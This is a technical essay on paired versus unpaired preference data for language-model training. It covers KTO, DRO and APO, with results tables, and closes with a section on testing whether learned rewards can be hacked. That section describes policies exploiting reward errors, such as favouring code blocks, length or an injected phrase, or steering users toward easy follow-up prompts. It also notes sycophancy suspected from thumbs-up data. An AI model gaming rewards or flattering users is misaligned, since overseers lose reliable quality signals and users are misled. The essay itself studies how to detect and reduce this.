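At HelpSteer's ρ of 0.26, one rated pair is worth 2.7 unpaired ratings, so an unpaired rating is worth using only if it costs less than 37% as much as a pair. For complexity ratings, where ρ is 0.68, it must cost less than 16% as much.

Having paid annotators rate one response instead of two does not save enough to reach these prices. If each prompt costs c_x and each rating costs c_y, an unpaired rating costs (c_x + c_y)/(c_x + 2c_y) times as much as a pair, which is never less than half. Unpaired ratings therefore have to come from cheaper sources, such as users, and such sources are often noisier. If users' ratings had twice the variance of annotators', the break-even price would fall from 37% to 18.5% of the cost of a pair.

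The threshold is higher when the developer wants to estimate the effect of a feature, such as length, from randomly drawn responses. Taking differences within random pairs discards half the variation in the feature, so unpaired ratings are worth using if each costs less than 1 − ρ, or 74%, of the price of a pair. A mixed model also uses the pair averages, which lowers the threshold to (1 − ρ²)/2, or 47%.

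Matched comparisons can also be collected cheaply. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) show ordinary users two answers to their own prompt and ask which is better. The answers come from two different models or two versions of one model, and this asymmetry lets the researchers estimate how carefully each user chooses and filter the data accordingly. A developer who can show users two answers should compare the cost of a thumbs-up with the cost of a choice, because the choice may cost only slightly more.

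### Choices and thumbs instead of ratings

Most annotators choose the better response instead of rating both. If gaps are small and errors are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a choice keeps 64% of the information in the difference between two ratings. The break-even price for unpaired ratings therefore rises from 37% to 58% of the cost of a choice.

That figure compares a choice with a full numerical rating, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also loses information. If half of all answers get a thumbs-up, each label keeps 64% of the information in a rating, the same share as a choice, so the break-even price returns to 37%. If 90% get a thumbs-up, each label keeps only 34%, and the break-even price falls to 20%. These figures assume that a side-by-side choice has the same error as two separate ratings.

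### The bias that more ratings cannot remove

A developer can choose between paired and unpaired ratings on price alone only if the unpaired estimate is unbiased. Prompt-level confounding can leave a bias b even after the developer adjusts for known features of the prompt. The mean squared error of an estimate from N unpaired ratings is then 4σ²/N + b², so collecting more ratings can't reduce it below b².

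Suppose σ = 1, so b is measured in standard deviations of a rating, and b = 0.1, which is about 0.09 points out of 4 on HelpSteer's scale. The unpaired mean squared error cannot go below b² = 0.01. With ρ = 0.26, the matched error is 1.48/P, which reaches 0.01 at P = 148. So 148 rated pairs give a smaller mean squared error than any number of unpaired ratings. With choices instead of ratings, the developer would need about 233 pairs.

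Unpaired ratings can still be the better purchase for a small study. If an unpaired rating costs a fraction k of a pair, it gives the smaller error as long as the budget would buy fewer than

(2(1 − ρ) − 4k)/b²

pairs. The table gives this limit for ρ = 0.26.

| Remaining bias, in standard deviations | Ratings are free | Ratings cost 10% of a pair | Ratings cost 25% of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,700 pairs | 2,700 pairs | 1,200 pairs |
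| 0.05 | 592 | 432 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 108 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 27 | 12 |

The bias of unpaired ratings matters far more than their price. Halving the bias quadruples the limit, while making the ratings free, rather than 10% of the price of a pair, raises it by only 37%. In the earlier code-block example, where the bias was 0.48 points, six pairs that each compare an answer with code to one without would be more accurate than any number of unpaired ratings.

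A developer who controls the product can avoid most of this bias by randomly choosing whether each user sees an answer from A or B. The prompt effect then adds noise but no bias, and the break-even price is again the right test. Some bias can remain if the kinds of users who choose to rate A's answers differ from those who choose to rate B's. Randomizing also does not change what users reward, which can include flattery. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up data had helped make a 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic.

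### KTO's reference point

Methods that train a policy on unpaired ratings need something to take the place of the second response. In DPO, the rejected response to the same prompt provides the standard against which training judges the chosen one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, uses a single number instead. Write u(x, y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The loss for one response is

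thumbs-up: λ_D [1 − σ(β(u(x, y) − z₀))]

thumbs-down: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u(x, y)))]

Here σ( ) is the logistic function, λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two labels (both 1 by default), and z₀ is the reference point. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

In the derivation, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model on the prompt. Estimating that would require sampling new responses, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average u over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They use the result as z₀ for every response in the batch. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes the same procedure.

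The reference point z₀ does not remove the prompt effect. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so the gradient always raises the probability of a response with a thumbs-up and lowers the probability of one with a thumbs-down, and z₀ changes only the size of the step. z₀ also depends on the two models' probabilities, so it contains no information about how generously people rate a prompt.

In the earlier two-prompt example, both answers to the easy prompt got a thumbs-up and both answers to the hard prompt got a thumbs-down. KTO would raise the probability of the worse answer to the easy prompt and lower the probability of the better answer to the hard prompt. The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for an overall excess of thumbs-up, but they are the same for every prompt.

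A shared reference point still seems to help training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 49.5%. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to language models that generate text by filling in masked words. Using the batch average of an estimate of u as the reference point, rather than no reference point, raised the win rate against the starting model by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points across three settings. They attribute the gain to more stable updates, which is consistent with the reference point not being specific to individual prompts.

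### DRO's baseline for each prompt

Direct reward optimization (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. With h as the rating and τ as the strength of the penalty for drift, its loss is

½ [h(x, y) − V(x) − τ u(x, y)]²

DRO-V, the tested version of DRO, uses one network for the policy and a second to predict V(x). If every rating for prompt x rises by c(x), raising V(x) by the same amount leaves the loss and the best policy unchanged. DRO can therefore remove any prompt effect that adds the same amount to every rating for that prompt. At the optimum, V(x) equals τ log Z(x), the normalizing term that DPO removes by subtraction and DRO has to estimate.

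The baseline V(x) is hard to estimate from one rating per prompt, because a high rating could mean an easy prompt or a good answer. A network that memorized the ratings could set V(x) to each prompt's single rating, which would make the training loss zero without changing the policy. Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy and baseline are unique, but the proof requires data covering every response the reference model could give. In practice V(x) has to generalize from similar prompts, so it adjusts for known prompt features, and any part of a(x) that it fails to predict remains in the training signal. When thumbs-down and thumbs-up are coded as 0 and 1, V(x) can remove a prompt's average approval rate, but gaps between responses will still look smaller on prompts where nearly everyone approves.

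### Why an error in the baseline biases the policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a poor baseline makes training noisier but does not change its average direction. That is because the policy generates its own training responses. The part of DRO's update that depends on the ratings is the average of

(h(x, y) − V(x)) ∇log π(y|x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If V(x) is too low by ε, the update gains ε times the average of ∇log π(y|x). When the responses come from π itself, this average is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and raising some means lowering others. When another model μ supplied the responses, the average is generally not zero, and the update favours whatever μ produced often.

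For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, both accurately rated 1. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and so does the best policy, but the logged data contain the first answer 80% of the time. With τ = 1, the correct baseline V(x) is 1, and minimizing the DRO loss with that baseline gives the best policy. If V(x) is fixed at 0 instead, the policy that minimizes the loss picks the first answer 67% of the time, and if V(x) is fixed at 2, it does so only 20% of the time.

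Richemond and colleagues bound this error. If V is held fixed and π_V is the policy that results, then for every response

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/τ) max_y |(V^π(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where π* is the best policy and V^π(x) is the correct baseline for π_V. The bound is zero if the baseline is right or if the policy matches the model that supplied the data. Fresh ratings of the current model's own answers are therefore safer than old logs from a different model. A single baseline for all prompts gives the best policy only if every prompt has the same correct baseline.

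### Tests of KTO against DPO

To compare KTO with DPO on preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. There was no significant difference on the smaller Pythia models. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tried keeping only one response per prompt, chosen at random.

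| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO with a loss curve like DPO's | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

KTO with one response per prompt beat DPO on mathematics and reasoning while using half as many responses. A second test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with ranked answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to the dataset's in 60.0% of cases after DPO, 65.2% after KTO with all responses, and 63.1% after KTO with one response per prompt, which used 72% less data. The 90% confidence intervals were about 3.6 points either side, so the difference between 63.1% and 60.0% could be due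 to chance.

The last row of the table suggests that most of KTO's advantage on mathematics and reasoning came from its loss function, although these results are often read as evidence that pairs are unnecessary. The version of KTO in that row used the same unpaired labels but replaced the logistic curve with its logarithm, as in DPO, and nearly all of the advantage disappeared. KTO's curve flattens at both ends, so it gives little weight to responses that are already very unlikely or very likely under the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects training from mislabelled data, and they expect DPO to do better when preferences have little noise.

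The one-response test also used labels that came from comparisons. A response counted as desirable because it beat another answer to the same prompt, so an easy prompt was no more likely than a hard one to supply a desirable response. The comparison had therefore removed the prompt's effect on the label before the researchers discarded the other answer. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels from real users would include that effect. The test shows that KTO can learn from single responses with matched labels, but not whether a developer should buy unpaired ratings from users.

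### DRO against KTO

The comparison of DRO with KTO used UltraFeedback ratings and two language models of the older T5 design, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Google's PaLM 2 judged the answers. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

DRO had more informative labels, however, because it trained on numerical ratings, while KTO used only whether each rating was above the average for its batch. A second experiment compared two baselines for DRO using the same ratings. With one value for the whole batch, the policy beat the starting model 72.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% when the value could vary. This supports the theory that a shared baseline hurts performance, but the paper describes the alternative as one value per token, so the gain may not come entirely from differences between prompts. Richemond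 and colleagues did not test DPO, and some prompts may have appeared with several responses, which would have made V(x) easier to learn than from users' ratings.

### The same loss with and without pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, provide a closer comparison, perhaps without intending to. One of their losses, APO-zero, is

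−σ(βu(x, y_c)) + σ(βu(x, y_r))

for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. This is a sum of two separate terms, one per response. Their unpaired version is KTO with z₀ fixed at zero, which has the same two terms apart from a constant. They also tested KTO in both forms. In each case the main difference is whether the two responses to a prompt enter training together or separately.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training.

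| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero, paired | APO-zero, unpaired | KTO, paired | KTO, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo lightly revised the model's answer | 0.55 | 7.65 | 1.40 | 2.15 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4-turbo judged two of the model's answers | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 | 2.45 | 3.50 |
| Ready-made pairs from other models | 1.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −2.70 | −1.20 | −3.25 |

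Matching can reduce noise in gradients as well as in ratings. Keeping both responses of a pair in the same batch improved APO-zero by more than 6 points on the revised answers. A revised answer shares most of its text with the original, and at the start of training the opposite updates on the shared opening cancel exactly if both responses are in the same batch. Otherwise, updates on the shared text push the policy one way and later the other, which adds noise.

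That explanation does not fit KTO, which did better unpaired on three of the four datasets, including the revised answers. Other details changed too. If the batch size stayed at 16 examples, each step used half as many responses in the unpaired runs. Each figure is also the best of 18 checkpoints, selected using the test itself, and with 988 questions a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The safest conclusion is that changes in batching can move results by several points even when the responses, the labels and the loss on each response stay the same. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two methods is therefore weak evidence about paired and unpaired data.

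### A newer comparison on code

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, trained models with DPO and KTO on the same pool of candidate programs. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, of which at most one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed were kept. DPO needs both, while KTO could also use problems that had only one of the two. The pass rates on the two hardest benchmarks follow.

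| Model | BigCodeBench Hard: start | DPO | KTO | LiveCodeBench: start | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The two methods are practically tied. On two of the models, KTO leads by only one of the 148 problems in BigCodeBench Hard. Retraining KTO on the 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.006 on these benchmarks, about as large as most of the gaps between the methods.

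This study comes closer to real unpaired data, because each program passed or failed on its own and hard problems produced more failures. But KTO also had more data. For the DeepSeek model, 5,018 problems supplied 6,573 programs. If every problem supplied at least one, only 1,555 supplied both a pass and a failure, so DPO trained on about 3,100 programs and KTO on more than twice as many. For the Qwen models, KTO also trained on 5,018 verified reference solutions. The learning rates also differed. The extra unpaired programs seem to have added little, though the noise is too large to be sure. The theory of matched pairs would predict this for problems where every answer gets the same label.

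### Separating format, prompts and loss

To choose between paired and unpaired data, a developer needs to know the separate effects of the label format (whether people judge a response alone or against another), the number of prompts that a fixed number of responses covers, and the loss function. Most of these experiments change all three together.

| Comparison | Label format | Prompts and responses | Loss |
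|---|---|---|---|
| KTO and DPO on UltraFeedback | Both from comparisons | Same | Different |
| KTO with one response and DPO | Both from comparisons | Same prompts, half the responses | Different |
| KTO with two loss curves | Same | Same | Different |
| DRO and KTO | Numbers and above-or-below labels | Same | Different |
| APO-zero, paired and unpaired | Same | Same, but batched differently | Same |
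| KTO and DPO on code | Same pass-or-fail tests | More responses for KTO | Different |

None of these comparisons tests the main potential advantage of unpaired data, which is that 10,000 ratings can cover 10,000 prompts instead of 5,000. The one-response tests discarded half or more of the responses without adding any prompts. In one comparison, Jindal and colleagues' model beat its starting point 65.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on about 350,000 pairs, but they point out that the data also differed in quantity and source.

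One dataset could separate the three effects. Annotators would rate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts and one response to each of another 5,000. To measure the value of covering more prompts, the developer could use the same loss to train on two sets of 10,000 ratings, one with both responses to the first 5,000 prompts and one with a single response to all 10,000. Training DPO and KTO on the paired responses would measure the effect of the loss. Training KTO twice on the same responses, labeled first by whether each response won its pair and then by whether its rating was above a fixed threshold, would measure how much leaving the prompt effect in the labels hurts performance.

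### Using both kinds of data

A developer who already has plenty of user ratings may want to add them to a smaller set of pairs. This can make the estimate worse if the ratings are biased. Suppose, as before, that σ = 1, ρ = 0.26 and the bias is 0.1, and that the developer has 10,000 unpaired ratings. The usual method of combining two estimates ignores bias because it weights each estimate only by the inverse of its variance.

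| Rated pairs | Error, pairs alone | Error, ratings alone | Error, weighted by variance | Error, best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0148 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0104 | 0.0065 | 0.0013 |

With 1,000 pairs, adding the ratings in the usual way makes the mean squared error more than four times as large. Simply adding the two training losses carries a similar risk, because the larger dataset can dominate. The best weights avoid this, but they depend on the size of the bias. Even with unlimited ratings, the developer would need at least 1,160 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.1. With that many pairs, the ratings add little accuracy, so it seems wiser to assume a plausible bias when setting the weights than to wait until one is detected.

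*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) adds an anchor term to pairwise losses such as DPO so that they can use unpaired data. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pairs to train a reward model that scores one response at a time, with an average relative improvement of 8.7% over its base models on two reward-model benchmarks. Training on pairs saves the cost of collecting ratings, except for the few that would still be needed for a fixed threshold. Combining ratings and preferences worked best in the HelpSteer2 experiments described earlier, but those ratings came from annotators who judged the same responses, not from users.

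For a reward model, the developer can keep most of the prompt effect out of the reward by giving the thumbs labels their own prompt term. The pairs train r(x, y) through the Bradley-Terry loss as usual, and the thumbs labels train

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(x, y) + b(x))

where b(x) is a separate output that the network computes from the prompt alone. Approval that the prompt predicts can then go into b(x) instead of raising the reward of whatever features are common on easy prompts. The level of r is free again under this model. A developer who needs comparable scores across prompts should use one constant in place of b(x), and check on held-out pairs that the thumbs labels have not made the ranking within prompts worse.

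## Testing whether the learned reward can be hacked

A reward model can rank held-out pairs well and still be a poor guide for training a policy. Training moves the policy towards whatever responses score highest, including kinds that the held-out pairs rarely contain. An error in the reward does harm only if the policy can raise its score by exploiting it.

### Errors within and out of reach

Let d(x, y) be the learned reward minus the true quality of response y to prompt x. Split it into an offset c(x), which is the average error over the reference model's responses to x, and a remainder s(x, y), which averages zero over those responses. When training turns the reference model into a policy π, the learned reward rises by more than true quality does, and the excess is

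E_π[d] − E_ref[d] = E_π[s]

where E averages over prompts and responses. The offset drops out because the policy answers the same prompts before and after training. Matched comparisons leave c(x) undetermined, but a policy that gives one answer to each fixed prompt cannot exploit it.

The policy can exploit the remaining error in the learned reward whenever it can vary the feature that causes it. In the code-block example, a reward model fitted to pooled ratings gives a code block +0.38 when its true effect is −0.1. If the policy increases its use of code blocks from 50% to 100% of responses, the average learned reward rises by 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, while average true quality falls by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

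The best policy multiplies the odds of a code block on every prompt by e^(0.38/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. With β = 0.1, code block use rises from 80% to 99% on coding prompts and from 20% to 92% on chat, which brings overall use to 96%. With the correct slope of −0.1, overall use would fall to 34%.

Average quality may not reveal the problem. When the penalty is strong, true quality changes by roughly the within-prompt covariance between true quality and learned reward, divided by β. Code blocks contribute −0.1 × 0.38 × 0.16 = −0.006 to that covariance, where 0.16 is the variance of code use within prompts. If the reward model also correctly tracked real quality differences with a variance of 0.03 squared points, the gain would be five times as large as the loss. The policy would then improve on average while adding code that people mildly dislike to its chat replies.

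A policy can exploit the offset c(x) when it can influence its next prompt. In a conversation, the second prompt x₂ contains the user's reply to the first response y₁, so a policy trained on r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) can increase its reward by steering the user towards prompts with a high c(x₂). Suppose the reward is 2 points higher on easy follow-up questions than on hard ones, whatever the answer. If one opening reply leads to a hard follow-up 80% of the time and an equally good reply does so 20% of the time, the second earns 1.2 points more on average. An agent that chooses which tasks to attempt can exploit the offset in the same way.

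Subtracting the average reward of several replies at the same point in a conversation cancels the offset at each turn, but it also removes any credit for leading the conversation somewhere useful. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same message keeps this credit, but annotators have to read more.

| Error in the learned reward | One answer to a fixed prompt | A conversation the model can steer |
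|---|---|---|
| Offset shared by all responses to a prompt | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Wrong slope on a feature of the response | Within reach | Within reach |
| Offset that the network has attached to a response format | Within reach | Within reach |

### What a shared prompt leaves open

Differencing within pairs corrects the slope for code blocks, but not for features that differ within the pair and correlate with quality, such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the chosen response is longer in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whether annotators prefer length itself or the extra information that often comes with it.

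Matching also weakens the training signal for using the prompt, since the prompt matters only where it changes which response is better. Each response usually appears under a single prompt, and a function of the two responses can often predict the label without the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset where the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

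Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by keeping each pair of responses and replacing its prompt with others from the same dataset. On two datasets used in the model's training, the gaps between the two responses' rewards stayed centred near their original values.

That result is worrying, but a gap that persists when the prompt changes is not necessarily an error, because a response with broken grammar or a false date is worse than a clean one under almost any prompt. The test is more decisive when the new prompt should reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues built such cases for training by adding an instruction to be as short or as long as possible and swapping the labels, so that the previously rejected response became the preferred one. Ordinary training on a mixture of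 original and reversed pairs reduced average accuracy on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4%. The reward model had learned a length preference from the reversed pairs and applied it to prompts that didn't ask for short or long answers.

### Training on responses to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained the reward model to take the prompt into account by adding responses that do not answer it. For each training prompt, they took the two original responses and four more from two randomly chosen examples. An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, which gives eight new comparisons, and two off-topic responses tie, which gives six. Most of these comparisons were too easy to be of much use in training, so the researchers scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from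 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

They trained both versions from Gemma-2-9b-it, as models that read two responses together and predict the winner. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on hard chat rose by 14 points, while accuracy on reasoning fell by 4. The effect on policies was larger:

| How the reward model was used | Ordinary: length-adjusted win rate | With added responses | Ordinary: average characters | With added responses |
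|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 responses | 36.9% | 47.7% | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 responses | 40.5% | 62.8% | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, whose length adjustment favours shorter responses. Without the adjustment, the DPO policy's win rate rises by only 2 points (from 41.1% to 43.3%) instead of 19. The policies clearly became less wordy, but how much their answers improved depends on how far one trusts the adjustment.

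To test hacking more directly, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, so that a reward model could learn to favor the phrase itself. They then added it at random to responses on new prompts. The reward model trained with off-topic responses picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did, whether it chose among 8 responses or 64.

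The label counts show why. In the original pairs, a response with the phrase always wins. Off-topic responses also contain the phrase but lose to on-topic ones, so before filtering, a response with the phrase wins only about 56% of decided comparisons against responses without it.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues go too far when they argue that training on the added data removes any effect of such artifacts on the predicted preference. A reward could give a large bonus to on-topic responses and a small extra bonus to those that also contain the phrase. This reward fits the new labels, because it ranks every on-topic response above every off-topic one and ties all the off-topic ones, but it still favours the phrase in the original pairs. If the method works anyway, this is probably because networks tend to learn simpler rules in which the phrase counts in every response or in none.

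The tie labels, which most directly train for indifference, made little difference in this study. Leaving them out changed the DPO policy's win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised its MT-Bench score. Work outside the original team supports the method as a whole. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes it as effective, and it beat ordinary training in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

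Mao and colleagues add no data. They split the reward gap of each pair into a prompt-free part Δ₂ and a prompt-related remainder, and choose Δ₂ so that the remainder favours neither response on average over prompts:

E_x[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δ₂)] = 1/2

The left side falls as Δ₂ rises, so a binary search finds the answer without training another model. The average weights each prompt by how likely it was to have produced the two responses. Each training step then updates on the pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and puts most of the others back for later.

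On data in which 80% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. On 300,000 ordinary pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy was 72% with standard training, 77% with off-topic responses added and 82% with the new method. When reward models trained on the SHP dataset of Reddit answers were used to choose the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.8% with standard training, 41.1% with off-topic responses added and 44.7% with the new method.

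The weighting causes a problem for very specific responses. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced a pair, almost all the weight falls on that prompt, and the equation assigns the whole reward gap to the prompt-free part. The reward gap between two proofs of one theorem would then seem to ignore the prompt, even if it depended heavily on it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the split may not match the true values, and they do not use the prompt-related part as a score. Their method is safer to use for ordering the training data than for measuring how much a model ignores prompts.

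### Pairs that differ by one edit

Another way to address the problem is to match the answers more closely. If two answers share the prompt and nearly all of their text, fewer features can serve as shortcuts. Researchers create such pairs by having a language model edit one answer to produce the other.

The revised answers in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments with paired and unpaired losses come from this approach. The model being trained writes the losing response, and GPT-4-turbo improves it with as few changes as possible. The two responses share 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two ordinary samples from the same model and 24% when GPT-4-turbo writes an answer from scratch.

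The increase from 39% to 43% is modest, so these pairs still differ in much more than one respect. In the researchers' example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants but also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. GPT-4-turbo has edited every winner and no loser, so its style perfectly predicts the label. The researchers did not test whether the trained policy had also learned this style.

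Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, target the edits more narrowly. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that determine quality for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, and the better version gets the preference label. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The loss on a tie is

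−½[log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)]

which is smallest when the reward gap Δr is zero. Nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance.

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits, and retrained the off-topic method for comparison. These are the RewardBench results for Gemma-2-9B-IT with a Bradley-Terry reward model:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
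|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Off-topic responses added | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over the off-topic method comes from safety, and Crome does worse on hard chat. In a related set-up, its lead over the off-topic method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini as editor, so some of the benefit comes from the editor's ability. Unlike in the earlier study, tie labels mattered here, since every version with some kind of tie was more robust than a version trained on the edits alone.

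Srivastava and colleagues also had reward models pick the best of N responses to 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Crome's pick beat the ordinary model's pick 28% to 14% at N = 4 and 45% to 22% at N = 32. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons at both sizes, and the margin widened because the judge declared fewer ties. Srivastava and colleagues present the wider margin as evidence of robustness to rare shortcuts, which are more likely to turn up in a large sample, but the result doesn't show that Crome's advantage grows under stronger selection.

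The theory assumes an ideal edit that changes one attribute and nothing else, but real edits usually change other attributes too. Correcting an explanation, for example, usually makes it longer, so a reward model can learn from the edited pair to reward length. The Bradley-Terry model also tends to underestimate how reliable the labels are when two responses are nearly identical.

### Using edits to detect a shortcut

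Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to measure a reward model's behaviour and never as training examples. Simple rules strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the chosen response while keeping its content. The method records how much the reward gap changes and how often the preference flips. From these it computes a sensitivity score s for the pair and multiplies the pair's loss by

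max(0.1, 1 − s)

Weights computed before training made the reward model worse than an unweighted one, because a model that has not yet learned any preferences has no shortcuts to detect. Recomputing the weights throughout training gave the best results.

The main test was RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate content from style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons. Style favours the correct answer in the three Easy comparisons and the incorrect answer in the three Hard ones. In the three Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

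We can use these scores to estimate roughly how much a reward model relies on style. Suppose that reward gaps are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, and that style adds a fixed amount to the gap on Easy pairs and subtracts the same amount on Hard pairs. The accuracies on those two sets then determine how much correct content and richer style each raise the reward on average, in standard deviations of the gap. The table gives these estimates for the results of Liu, Miao and colleagues and for those of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who reweight training pairs by their estimated effect on the benchmark's losses.

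| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content advantage | Style advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted for 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted for 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

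The estimates are only approximate, since they predict accuracy on the Normal pairs 2 to 4 points too low, but they can still distinguish two kinds of improvement that look alike on the Hard pairs. DynaCF slightly reduced the reliance on style and improved the judgement of content. Reweighting for three targets removed about two-thirds of the reliance on style but did not improve the judgement of content, so Easy accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as Hard accuracy rose. The training targets for the reweighted models came from RM-Bench, so their scores on it are not an independent test. On RewardBench 2, the reweighted models lost 1.4 and 4.3 points.

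The three-target version's accuracy fell sharply on safety-related prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. This was a side effect of correcting a bias that seemed unrelated to judging such prompts. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that whenever developers remove the reward for one feature, the policy may shift to a correlated one instead. They also argue that no score on a fixed test set can show whether this will happen.

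Suppose length and expressed confidence are jointly normal among the reference model's responses to each prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and the drift penalty β is 1. The best policy then shifts the average of each feature by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times the correlation between the two features. If the weight on length is removed, the policy still shifts average length by 0.5 times the correlation.

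| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in length: before | After | Shift in confidence: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

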